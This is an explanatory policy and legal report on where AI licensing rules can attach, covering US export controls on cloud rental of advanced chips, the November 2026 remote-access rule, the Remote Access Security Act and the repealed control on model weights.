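# Which AI activities need a licence: cloud access, custody of model weights and deployment by third parties

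## What an AI licence can attach to

An AI licence is a government permission that a company or person must have before doing some specified thing with advanced AI chips or models. It is unrelated to the software licence under which a developer lets customers use a product. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which require licences for many exports of AI chips. In June 2026 the United States also issued a licence order covering models from the American developer Anthropic. The European Union has rules on placing models on its market, and China has filing rules for AI services that companies offer to the public.

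Each of these governments had to decide which step triggers its rule. A government could require a licence when a manufacturer sells a chip, when the buyer rents it out, when a developer trains a model on it, when a cloud company sells use of the model, or when an office worker asks the model a question. A rule that covers one of these steps may not cover the next.

### Licences and weaker duties

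A licence rule bans an activity unless certain conditions are met. BIS's *General prohibitions and determination of applicability* sets out ten prohibitions, and a company may not do what they describe unless it holds a licence or, for some of them, fits a published exception. A company that needs a licence may not go ahead while its application is pending.

Governments also use instruments weaker than a licence. In a filing, a company gives an office specified documents and may then go ahead. (If the office can refuse the filing, and the company may not launch until the office accepts it, the filing is effectively a licence.) A reporting duty requires a company to tell the government certain facts but lets the company decide whether to go ahead. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked, imposed such a duty. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*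 explains that the order required companies to report on the most powerful models they were developing or intended to develop. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the order covered general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. In a voluntary review, a developer lets a government body test a model before release, but the developer may decline the test or release the model even after a bad result.

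A power to halt a release is stronger than any of these, but unlike a licence, it lets the developer release the model until an authority orders it to stop. The authority must therefore notice the problem and act first. Delay hurts the government, because the model is already in use, rather than the applicant, as it would under a licence rule.

### The chain from chip to user

An AI licence can attach to any of six roles. The chip owner has title to the specialised processors on which AI models run. The cloud host operates the servers that contain them. The developer trains the model. The holder of the weights has custody of the numbers that training produces and can run the model with enough hardware. An intermediary, such as a cloud platform or a reseller, gives users access to the developer's model. The end user uses the model.

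One company can fill nearly all of these roles. Heim, Fist and colleagues observed in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that the most advanced AI research was happening at or with a handful of very large cloud companies, some of which also build models. A company that trains on its own servers has no customer to identify and no sale to record, but Heim and colleagues argued that it should not avoid a cloud host's duties by calling its usage internal.

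The developer of a model is often a different party from the company serving it, and the user is usually a third, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training*, a classification of ways to control models once they are running. Existing thresholds mostly don't account for this, because they attach to the computation used in training and so to the developer.

In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) proposed a licensing scheme that could cover several companies, using Microsoft and OpenAI as his example. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre. OpenAI would need one to train a frontier model there and another to offer the finished model to customers. Smith also allowed for simpler designs, including a single licence for deployment with conditions on how the developer had trained the model. He doubted that licensing deployment alone was enough, since a foreign state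 could steal a model from a badly secured cluster before its release.

One company can enforce a licence requirement that applies to another. Heim and colleagues wanted cloud hosts to keep records, verify what customers tell them and, in some cases, refuse to run an unlicensed model. Airlines play a similar role when they check passengers' identities and deny boarding under government rules.

### Object, place, person, purpose, act

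A licence can attach to an object, a place, a person, a purpose or an act, and American export law uses all five. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* tells exporters to ask what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it and what else the recipient does.

Under US export rules, a licence requirement can attach to an object, a place, a person, a purpose or an act. The object might be a chip on the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of sensitive goods. Place matters too, because the seller checks the destination against a chart, and the same chip may need a licence for one country but not for another. The requirement can also depend on who the buyer is. Selling to a company on BIS's Entity List may require a licence for goods that its neighbours can buy freely. End-use controls attach to a purpose, so even an ordinary server needs a licence if the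 seller knows that the buyer will use it to build certain missiles. Finally, an act can need a licence even when nothing is shipped, as when an American engineer works at a foreign chemical weapons plant.

Most real rules combine two or more of these, and AI makes some of them harder to apply. Models have no equivalent of a chip's published specifications, so lawmakers have to choose between measuring what went into a model and measuring what it can do. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that training computation is easy to measure and developers can estimate it before training starts, but it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. It is also becoming a less reliable proxy. Ansari gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps 10^24 if it can try many answers and pick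 among them.

A licence is also hard to tie to a place, because the server, the user and the company running the model may be in three different countries, and the customer may not know where the server is. InfoQ (2026), a software trade publication, described a version of Anthropic's Claude on Microsoft's cloud that had a network address in Sweden but might do its computing in the United States. A rule about "use in Europe" would have to specify which of these locations counts.

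### Function and legal form

A form-based rule applies to an arrangement because of its legal form, such as a sale, a shipment or a named type of company. An example is "No one may ship this chip to country X without a licence." A function-based rule applies because of what the arrangement does, such as giving someone the use of a capability. "No one may give a person in country X the use of this chip without a licence" is function-based, so it covers selling the chip, renting out access to it and sharing a password for it.

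Under the US export rules administered by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a licence requirement can attach to several kinds of activity. An export is a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in the end use or end user of an item within one foreign country. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

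The first two terms depend on a border crossing. Someone who rents a chip over a network receives no shipment, which is why there is a gap in coverage for rented chips. The other two are closer to functional tests, since an in-country transfer can happen without the item moving and a deemed export can happen in a conversation.

Under American law, handing control of certain spacecraft to a foreign person counts as an export even if the spacecraft does not move, though the general definition of an export has no matching clause for chips. Anyone who would need a licence to transfer a piece of software also needs comparable permission to pass on a password or other access information for it, if they know the recipient will access the software without authorisation.

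Defining a licence by function is also difficult, because someone must decide where the function begins and ends. Heim and colleagues chose the term "compute provider" over "cloud" because "cloud" suggested a business model and they wanted to describe the activity of supplying computing power. They still excluded companies that sell access to ready-made models because, although these companies supply a great deal of computing power, their customers cannot direct it to a task such as training a new model.

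### Three layers of cloud service

That exclusion follows a standard division of cloud services into three layers. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the US standards agency, sorts services into these layers by what the customer controls.

In infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents processing, storage and networks and can run any software on them, including the operating system. The provider keeps control of the physical machines. An IaaS customer with enough AI chips can train a model or load weights obtained elsewhere.

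In platform as a service (PaaS), the provider also runs the operating system and storage. The customer supplies applications it has made or bought, and controls them and perhaps some settings of the environment they run in.

In software as a service (SaaS), the customer uses the provider's finished application through a browser or a program interface and controls little beyond personal settings. Querying a model on someone else's server is SaaS by this definition, even when a company's software automatically sends thousands of queries an hour.

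Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) and software as a service (SaaS) are labels for contracts, and several contracts can cover the same machine. For example, a developer rents servers from a cloud host under an IaaS contract, then charges the public to use a model running on them under a SaaS contract. A licence rule for IaaS covers the first contract but not the second, even though both use the same chips.

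### Four arrangements for one model

A government might want a say in who uses a powerful AI model. The model's developer could supply it in four ways. In *direct access*, the developer sells use of the model over the network. In *platform resale*, a cloud company hosts the weights and sells use under its own account. In *member access*, the developer keeps the weights and only approved organisations, often called trusted partners, may use the model. In a *customer-held copy*, the customer receives the weights and runs them on servers it owns or rents. One way to test a licence rule is to check how it affects each of the four.

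| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can cut off a user | Who knows the user's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Platform resale | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company |
| Member access | Developer | Developer, for a whole organisation; the organisation, for its own staff | Developer knows the organisation; the organisation knows the person |
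| Customer-held copy | Customer | Customer; also the cloud host, if the servers are rented | Customer |

"User" in the table means the account holder. If a bank builds a chatbot on the model, neither the developer nor the cloud company knows who the bank's customers are under any of these arrangements.

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs a service called Bedrock that comes close to pure platform resale. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies each developer's model software into accounts that AWS owns and operates. The developer cannot enter those accounts, so it sees neither the logs nor what customers type. AWS also enforces the rules. Its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says AWS may write to the address on a customer's account about suspected violations, including of the developer's own terms, and may suspend a customer who breaks the rules or does not reply.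 For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, with an exemption until the end of 2026 for some enterprise customers, and its own staff may review what the filters flag. However, AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting, compulsory for certain models, that lets AWS share customers' data with the developer.

The same AWS customer can also reach Anthropic's models by a second route, which gives direct access to a service run by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic operates this service and processes the data outside AWS's systems. AWS still handles the billing, but Anthropic sets the usage limits, as shown in the comparison of the two routes in Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*. The two routes would be treated alike under a rule based on who bills the customer, but not under one based on who runs the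 model.

Two rival AI models can run in the data centres of Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and appear on the same customer's bill even though different companies operate them. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*, customers sign in and pay for Claude through Azure, and Microsoft confirms that the computing takes place there, but Anthropic operates the model. Microsoft itself runs OpenAI's models on Azure, according to InfoQ. A licence rule addressed to "the host" would therefore leave Microsoft and Anthropic unsure which of them it meant in the case of Claude.

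The customer-held copy is the hardest of the four to undo. The developer can forbid misuse by contract but cannot turn the copy off. Ansari found that controls that work well on commercial platforms are less effective on copies that people run locally, and that a customer who retrains the weights can remove the safeguards inside the model. If the customer rents its servers, the cloud host can still turn them off, but a customer that owns its servers has no such host. It is also less clear whether a host would know to act. Heim and colleagues thought that a host could probably use information it already has to tell training from ordinary use and to measure how much computing a customer consumed. To learn finer details, such as what data a customer trains on, the host would need access to the customer's code and data.

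## Renting restricted chips through the cloud

American export rules require a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to a Chinese company, even if the chips are delivered to another country. Until November 2026, many export lawyers thought the same company could rent those chips in a third country without anyone needing a licence. They relied on BIS's definition of an export, which BIS had settled years before anyone rented chips to train large language models.

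### Three opinions on cloud computing

BIS issues advisory opinions, which are letters explaining how the EAR apply to a company's plans. Opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 dealt with cloud computing.

In January 2009 BIS concluded that the EAR did not cover the supply of computing power through grid or cloud computing, in which a customer sends work over a network to machines that someone else owns. An alert from the law firm WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), quotes the reason: the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." The chips stay in their racks, and the customer gets back the result of a calculation. According to a column by the Japanese company Timewell, the provider did not have to ask about the customer's nationality.

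In the 2011 opinion, BIS considered whether a cloud provider needed deemed-export licences for foreign administrators it employed in the United States who could see customers' controlled technical data while maintaining the servers. BIS decided that it did not, because the provider was not the exporter of its customers' data.

In 2014 BIS reaffirmed its 2009 position, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS took a similar view of software in several opinions. A company could host a program on an American server and let foreigners use it over the network without exporting anything, if they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

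A chip maker still needed any licence required to ship its chips to the data centre. But BIS's opinions suggested that once the chips had lawfully arrived in, say, Malaysia, the data centre could rent them to anyone, unless some other restriction applied.

### What Chinese companies could rent

BIS began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the restrictions a year later. According to an article in the National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then appeared among the top ten importers of such chips because operators were building data centres there to sell computing power to China. The article adds that some of the chips were probably smuggled on to China, so import figures alone cannot show how much computing power was rented.

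The best available estimate of the rentals comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Its *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* cites reports that China might remotely use the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. IAPS calculates that this would raise China's total access to advanced AI computing power by about 60 per cent in 2026, which implies a total of roughly 1.1 million H100 equivalents without the rentals. The figure depends on those reports being right, and IAPS treats it as a minimum.

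Before BIS wrote a rule about rentals, it had one way to limit them, by attaching conditions to sales licences. A licensing policy for chip sales to China, in the Federal Register (2026) of 15 January, required the buyer to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. That condition applies only to a buyer whose supplier needs a licence, so it did not bind a data centre that could import its chips without one.

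### Two versions of the Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, to give BIS clear power to regulate rentals. The House passed its version, H.R. 2683, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Senate has a narrower version, S. 3519. Both bills would let BIS write rules about "remote access" as a category alongside exports, reexports and transfers, but neither would itself require a licence.

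The two texts differ in whom and what they cover, according to IAPS and, for the House bill, Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

| | H.R. 2683 (House) | S. 3519 (Senate) |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access | Access over the internet and similar connections | Access through a "cloud infrastructure service" |
| Items | Anything subject to the EAR | Items on the Commerce Control List |
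| Persons | Foreign persons | Governments and companies of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and people under their jurisdiction; also Macau and Hong Kong |
| Cloud layers | Appears to include finished software (SaaS) | Rented machines (IaaS) only |

If a French engineer uses chip-design software on an American company's server, BIS could regulate that under the House text. It could not under the Senate text, because the engineer is not from a listed country and the service is finished software rather than a rented machine.

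IAPS thinks the Senate text is too narrow. The text would cover a Chinese company that rents bare machines to train a model, but not one that trains the same model on a managed platform. IAPS therefore wants the bill to include PaaS. Its proposed wording covers managed services on which a customer can "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate an artificial intelligence model." IAPS would keep the Senate's limit to items on the Commerce Control List, because extending the bill to everything under the EAR would bring in low-risk goods.

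IAPS also warns that including SaaS would give BIS clear authority over access to American AI models, because querying a hosted model is SaaS. It argues that Congress could use the bill to limit such controls, so that the executive branch relies less on powers poorly suited to models, rather than concluding that Congress should leave SaaS out. The word "operate" in IAPS's own amendment raises a similar problem. Customers of Amazon's Bedrock arguably "operate" the models they use there, in which case adding PaaS alone would give BIS some power over access to models.

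The bill was not law when WilmerHale wrote about it on 18 November 2026. According to Timewell, the House has passed versions of it twice, and both stalled in the Senate. Any version still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) without the new statute. It is an interim final rule, which applies while the agency is still taking comments. The rule came into force on 19 November 2026 and comments are open until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In its press release, BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the agencies disagreed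 about issuing it.

The rule adds section 744.24 to the EAR. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that supplies a restricted company with more than a set amount of computing power. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, BIS's list of countries under an American arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 of these countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The section also covers servers containing the chips, and a foreign manufacturer cannot avoid it by building the chips into its own products.

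The parent-company test covers a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese group. It does not cover the Shanghai office of a German group, at least as BIS words the test in the rule's introduction. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the restricted group more broadly, including companies located in these countries or owned or controlled from them. Ownership and control do appear in the rule, but in the part about what sellers must find out.

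### What the seller must find out

A seller needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the data centre's restricted customers at the time of the sale. Under the EAR, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable. BIS also added a note that makes it risky for a seller to avoid asking about those customers.

Under the note, a seller should obtain details of the checks that the data centre runs on its own customers and be able to show them to BIS. These checks must cover whether people or companies in restricted countries own or control a customer, directly or indirectly. According to the article in the National Law Review, BIS wanted to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. If the data centre cannot or will not provide the information, BIS will presume the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before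 shipping.

A server maker in Taiwan therefore has to look at the customers of the data centre it supplies. It has no contract with them and may never learn their names except from the data centre. The data centre has a commercial reason to cooperate, because it may not get its chips otherwise.

### Working out the threshold

The limit is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of a chip's speed. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The "aggregate TPP" of a group of chips is the sum of their individual TPPs.

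So 757 H100s come to 11,984,824 and stay under the limit, while 758 come to 12,000,656 and exceed it. The National Law Review article makes the same calculation for several products:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 5 |

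WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme published in January 2025 but never enforced, would have let a customer buy 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold. The rentals in IAPS's estimate would be nearly 900 times the new threshold.

TPP measures speed, so it doesn't reflect how long a customer keeps the chips. A company can rent 750 H100s for a year without going over the limit, but would exceed it by renting 800 for a day. With 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent of their top speed, 750 H100s would perform a little under 10^25 operations in a year. That is about a tenth of the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order, but plenty to train a smaller model or run an existing one.

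BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers" to stop customers from staying under the limit by spreading their rentals over several sites. It defines these as centres whose networks let them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole." The links can be digital as well as physical. If a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in Norway and another 400 in Spain, each site supplies 6,332,800 TPP, well below the limit. If the two sites are linked, they supply 12,665,600 TPP together and the rule applies. Large cloud companies often run their sites as one system, so many of their customers' rentals may have to be added together. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve restricted companies from the rest.

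It is less clear whether the limit applies to each restricted company separately or to all those renting from the same centre combined. WilmerHale says BIS counts the access that "companies" within the rule's scope receive, which suggests one total for all of them. Katten says the trigger is capacity supplied to "a" restricted company and advises operators to keep a running total for each customer group. Ten unrelated Chinese start-ups renting 100 H100s each would exceed the limit only on the first reading.

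### Access "to or for" a restricted company

The rule applies to computing power supplied "to or for" a restricted company, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by having someone else sign the rental contract. A separate article in the National Law Review (2026) confirms that the rule covers access through an intermediary.

Jones Day goes further and says that the rule requires a licence when someone uses remote access to train or supply models that then go to restricted companies. BIS's preamble, which explains the rule, supports this. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the passage, in which BIS applies the rule to an unrestricted customer that trains AI models for a restricted company, helps to train them or provides models to it. Katten and WilmerHale read the passage the same way. The reading therefore reflects what BIS intends, but it depends on the preamble's interpretation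 of the word "for", which a company challenging the rule could argue is too broad.

The part about providing models has the widest effect. For example, a French developer might rent 2,000 H100s in Sweden and sell a translation service built on its own model to customers that include a Chinese retailer. The Swedish data centre would then be supplying a customer that provides a model to a Chinese company, even though no Chinese company had rented a chip. It is unclear how much capacity to count. The whole cluster is far above 12,000,000 TPP, but the retailer's share of the traffic might use less than one chip.

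### When the customers change

A data centre may have no restricted customers when it buys its chips but sign one up a year later. In that case the seller has done nothing wrong, and the chips stay in the data centre.

BIS counts the change of use as an in-country transfer, so a data centre that starts supplying a restricted company above the threshold needs a licence. The owner or operator of the data centre, or whoever else makes the transfer, must get the licence, even if they took no part in the original export. A seller that ships chips without a licence must tell the recipient about this requirement in writing.

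Data centres that already had such customers when BIS published the rule must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to keep serving them. Those that do not will "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that BIS has not said which prohibition in the EAR these licences would exempt an operator from, or what counts as "significant" computing power, though it presumably meant the 12,000,000 threshold. Because the stated penalty concerns future supplies of chips, it is a serious threat to an operator that plans to buy more American hardware but matters much less to one that has all the chips it wants.

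BIS will decide applications case by case. Katten notes that direct sales to restricted companies mostly face a presumption of denial, so a Chinese company may find it easier to get permission to rent a chip than to buy one.

### Recommender systems

The rule has one exception based on how the customer uses the chips. No licence is needed if the data centre supplies computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that picks the next video in an app or suggests products in an online shop. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

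To qualify for the exception, the customer must use the system only to rank, filter or suggest things. A system that generates text, images or other new content does not qualify, so a shopping company that uses one rented cluster both to rank products and to write their descriptions would lose the exception. The supplier must also file a report with BIS that names the customer and gives the amount of computing power.

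Katten found that the rule's text and preamble contradict each other. The text excludes recommender systems from the licence requirement, but according to the preamble, data centres serving them may continue for 90 days and then need a licence. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

A data centre would also find the exception hard to enforce. A customer can switch the same chips from ranking videos to training a language model within hours. Recommender systems also need training, so even a host that can distinguish training from ordinary use may need access to the customer's code to identify what kind of model is being trained.

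### A licence for the chip, triggered by the service

Renting out a chip does not formally require a licence. The licence requirement still applies to the export, reexport or transfer of the hardware, but the rental triggers it. BIS probably had little choice but to take this approach, because the EAR has no category for remote access and Congress had not created one.

The main practical effect of this concerns data centres in the United States. Chips in Virginia have not left the country, and only a transfer within a foreign country counts as an in-country transfer. The National Law Review article concludes that the rule does not cover computing power rented from an American facility. A Chinese company can therefore rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering section 744.24, but not in Finland. If the aim is to keep computing power from Chinese companies, it should not matter where the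 chips are. The Remote Access Security Act would not have this gap, because it would give authority to control the access itself.

The same rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, however they will be used, because BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted from there. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the seller files monthly reports. Section 744.24 has no such exemption, so an American cloud company can import chips for its data centre in Singapore without a licence but needs one to rent them to a large Chinese customer.

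WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of this. BIS had argued for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed a change in the statute to control remote access. If that belief was right, parts of the rule exceed its powers. The requirement on new sales looks fairly safe, since BIS has long required exporters to get licences based on what a buyer will do with a product. Treating a new customer as a "transfer" looks weaker, because the operator has not moved anything or given anyone possession of a chip. It has only supplied a service of the kind that BIS declared outside its rules in 2009.

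### Were the rentals already illegal?

BIS also stated in the preamble that many of these rentals had already required a licence under a rule it issued three years earlier.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced a licence requirement, effective 17 November 2023, for advanced chips exported "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another restricted country. Lawyers generally thought this applied only when such a company received the chips. BIS now says, in passages quoted by Holland & Knight, that the requirement "is not, and has never been" limited in that way. In BIS's view, it also applies when a restricted company buys the chips, directly or indirectly, or remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS wants companies that broke the rule on this reading to report themselves.

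As BIS reads it, this older control depends on the share of a data centre's capacity that a customer uses, whereas section 744.24 depends on the amount of computing power. A small data centre that rents 150 of its 200 H100s to a Chinese company is far below 12,000,000 TPP, but it would fall under the 2023 control because the company uses 75 per cent of its capacity. A data centre that rents 1,000 of its 10,000 H100s to the same company would fall only under section 744.24.

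Several law firms object to BIS's assertions. Morrison Foerster calls them "contestable". The National Law Review article describes them as retroactive and points out that the 2023 rule never expressly mentioned delivering computing power as a service. The Legal 500 alert states that American export controls did not bar data centres from providing remote access before the new rule. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says only that the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" such access.

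BIS's conduct also supports the objectors' case. It left its 2009 and 2014 opinions standing, and it supported a bill to close a gap that it now says was already partly closed. It also let doubts grow about whether the 2023 requirement was still in force. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the AI Diffusion Rule moved part of the requirement to another section in January 2025. When BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters could not tell whether the older requirement still applied.

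BIS confirmed in 2026 that the requirement still applied. But Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reports that BIS also told bona fide data centre operators they need not stop using their chips because of this guidance, provided their activities were otherwise consistent with the EAR. An operator with Chinese customers could reasonably have found that reassuring.

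BIS's reading still has some merit. The 2009 opinion was about the service of providing computing power, whereas the 2023 rule is about exporting chips, so the two are compatible. If a supplier ships 5,000 chips to a Malaysian data centre that a Chinese company has commissioned and will fill, the supplier has, in the natural sense of the word, exported them "for" that company. BIS's case is much weaker where a data centre bought chips for general use and a Chinese customer later came to use more than half of them. No one exported those chips for the Chinese company, and BIS would have to show that the later change was a transfer under the rules in force at the time. The word "for" also doesn't clearly imply a 50 per cent threshold, so a company whose Chinese customer used 55 per cent of its capacity in 2024 could fairly argue that it had no warning.

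### The four arrangements under the rental rules

The November 2026 rule concerns chips, but because of the passage about providing models, it can affect all four ways an American developer might supply a model to, for example, a Chinese company.

With direct access, section 744.24 does not apply if the developer's servers are in the United States. If the developer rents more than 757 H100s in another country, it becomes a customer that provides models to a restricted company, and the data centre may need a licence even though the developer does not. A developer that owns the foreign data centre would have to apply for the licence itself.

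In platform resale, the duty falls on the cloud company, which usually runs the data centre and so would need the licence for its foreign sites. The developer may not know that the Chinese customer exists, and this rule does not require it to find out.

The rule applies to members in the same way as to anyone else, because BIS has not exempted organisations that a developer or government has approved. Its effect depends on where a member has its headquarters and whom it serves. A Japanese bank can use the model freely from a foreign data centre, but if it uses the model to provide an AI service to a Chinese company, the same licensing question arises for the data centre as if the Chinese company had direct access.

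The rule fits best when the customer holds its own copy of the model. If the Chinese company obtains the weights and runs them on rented chips abroad, the data centre needs a licence once it supplies more than 12,000,000 TPP. Below that amount, the company can run its copy without a licence unless it uses more than half of the data centre and BIS's reading of the 2023 rule holds. Sending the company the weights is a separate matter, and the November rule repealed the only control BIS had written specifically for model weights.

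Of the four arrangements, S. 3519 would let BIS regulate little beyond customers running their own copy of a model on rented machines, because the other three provide a finished model rather than just a machine. H.R. 2683 appears broad enough for BIS to require a licence for any of the four whenever a foreign user reaches the model over a network, even if the servers are in Virginia.

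## Holding and moving model weights

A company that has a model's weights and enough chips can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. BIS has written one control specifically for weights, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would also have rationed chips worldwide. BIS abandoned the control before any company had to comply.

### Classification 4E091

The control was a new entry on the Commerce Control List, numbered 4E091. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that it covered the weights of any closed model (one whose developer has not published the weights) trained using more than 10^26 operations. A company needed a licence to export, reexport or transfer these weights, whatever the destination.

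The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives the reasons for controlling model weights. The design of a model and its supporting code are often public, or a rival can reverse-engineer them more easily than it can train new weights. That makes the weights the part most worth stealing. Unlike smuggled chips, stolen weights can be copied without limit and sent anywhere at once.

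The threshold could also rise above 10^26 operations. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI laws, includes a note that 4E091 did not cover a model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. If matching that model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would be free of the control, but one trained with 4 × 10^26 would still need a licence, even if it did worse on the benchmarks. A developer could ask BIS to confirm that its model fell below the threshold.

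Guarding a model served little purpose when anyone could download an equally good one. But under the note, a Chinese company could have freed some American models from US export controls by publishing a strong enough model of its own.

The rule also covered weights that foreign developers had trained. If a foreign data centre used controlled chips, BIS treated the weights trained there as a product of American technology. A French developer training a large enough model on Nvidia chips in Norway would have needed a licence from BIS to send its own weights to a customer in India. Fine-tuning or compressing the model would not have changed this.

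### Who could receive the weights

An exception removed the licence requirement for companies from the United States and 18 partners, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Eligibility depended on where the company or its ultimate parent had its headquarters. An eligible company could keep the weights almost anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, provided the building was secure enough. A German bank could therefore have kept a copy in Brazil, while a Brazilian bank would have needed a licence to keep one in Germany. BIS would have reviewed the Brazilian bank's application with a presumption of denial.

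BIS made a similar allowance for employees. An Indian engineer with a permanent job at an American developer could work on the weights in California without a licence, although this access would otherwise have been a deemed export to India. A short-term contractor doing the same work might have needed a licence.

AGORA details the security conditions, which came from BIS's guidelines for approved data centres. The building had to meet the American government's high-security standard for cloud services, and an outside assessor had to check it every year. BIS allowed no windows in the server area and required either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. The operator could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the Chinese government, army or intelligence services. People who had worked for private Chinese companies needed extra vetting.

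The operator also had to keep the weights on machines that no other organisation used. It had to work out how fast data needed to flow out of each interface through which someone might reach the weights, and cap the rate at that level. If someone could still extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow interface, such as one for querying or fine-tuning the model.

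The six-month test would have covered most commercial services. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Extracting it in six months requires sending about 63 kilobytes, or roughly 20 pages of plain text, every second. A chatbot answering a thousand people at once can easily produce more than that. Most such services already use a narrow interface, though, so the condition would have been a small burden on them.

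### Training on rented chips

A company can also obtain weights by training a model on someone else's chips and downloading the result. Suppose an Indian developer rents servers in Virginia, trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and copies the weights to Mumbai. The developer exports the weights when it copies them to India. In BIS's long-standing view, the cloud provider does not export anything by renting out its machines.

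The Diffusion Rule dealt with this through a "red flag", BIS's term for a warning sign that a company should look into before going ahead. The red flag applied to anyone who supplied computing services to help train a covered model for a company from outside the listed countries. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. BIS warned that a provider might otherwise be aiding and abetting a violation.

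This gave the provider a reason to ask questions, but renting out the chips did not in itself require a licence. Nobody needed a licence if the Indian developer left its weights in Virginia and sold access to customers in Mumbai.

BIS was stricter about data centres abroad. A buyer that received chips under the exception had to promise not to rent them out for such training without BIS's permission. Operators that BIS had approved could not train covered models outside the listed countries either, though they could fine-tune one using no more than 25 per cent of the original training operations. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the limit was 5 × 10^25.

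The same operators could still sell access to finished models and rent chips to customers who wanted to run a model rather than train one. BIS said it would restrict these services only if it restricted them in the United States too. Its stated strategy was to control the location of weights and large chip clusters so that people around the world could keep using the models.

### The repeal

Companies were supposed to start complying on 15 May 2025 and to meet the storage conditions from January 2026. In May 2025, BIS told its enforcement officers not to enforce the rule and promised a formal repeal, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The repeal took another 18 months, during which 4E091 stayed in the regulations and exporters had only BIS's announcement to rely on.

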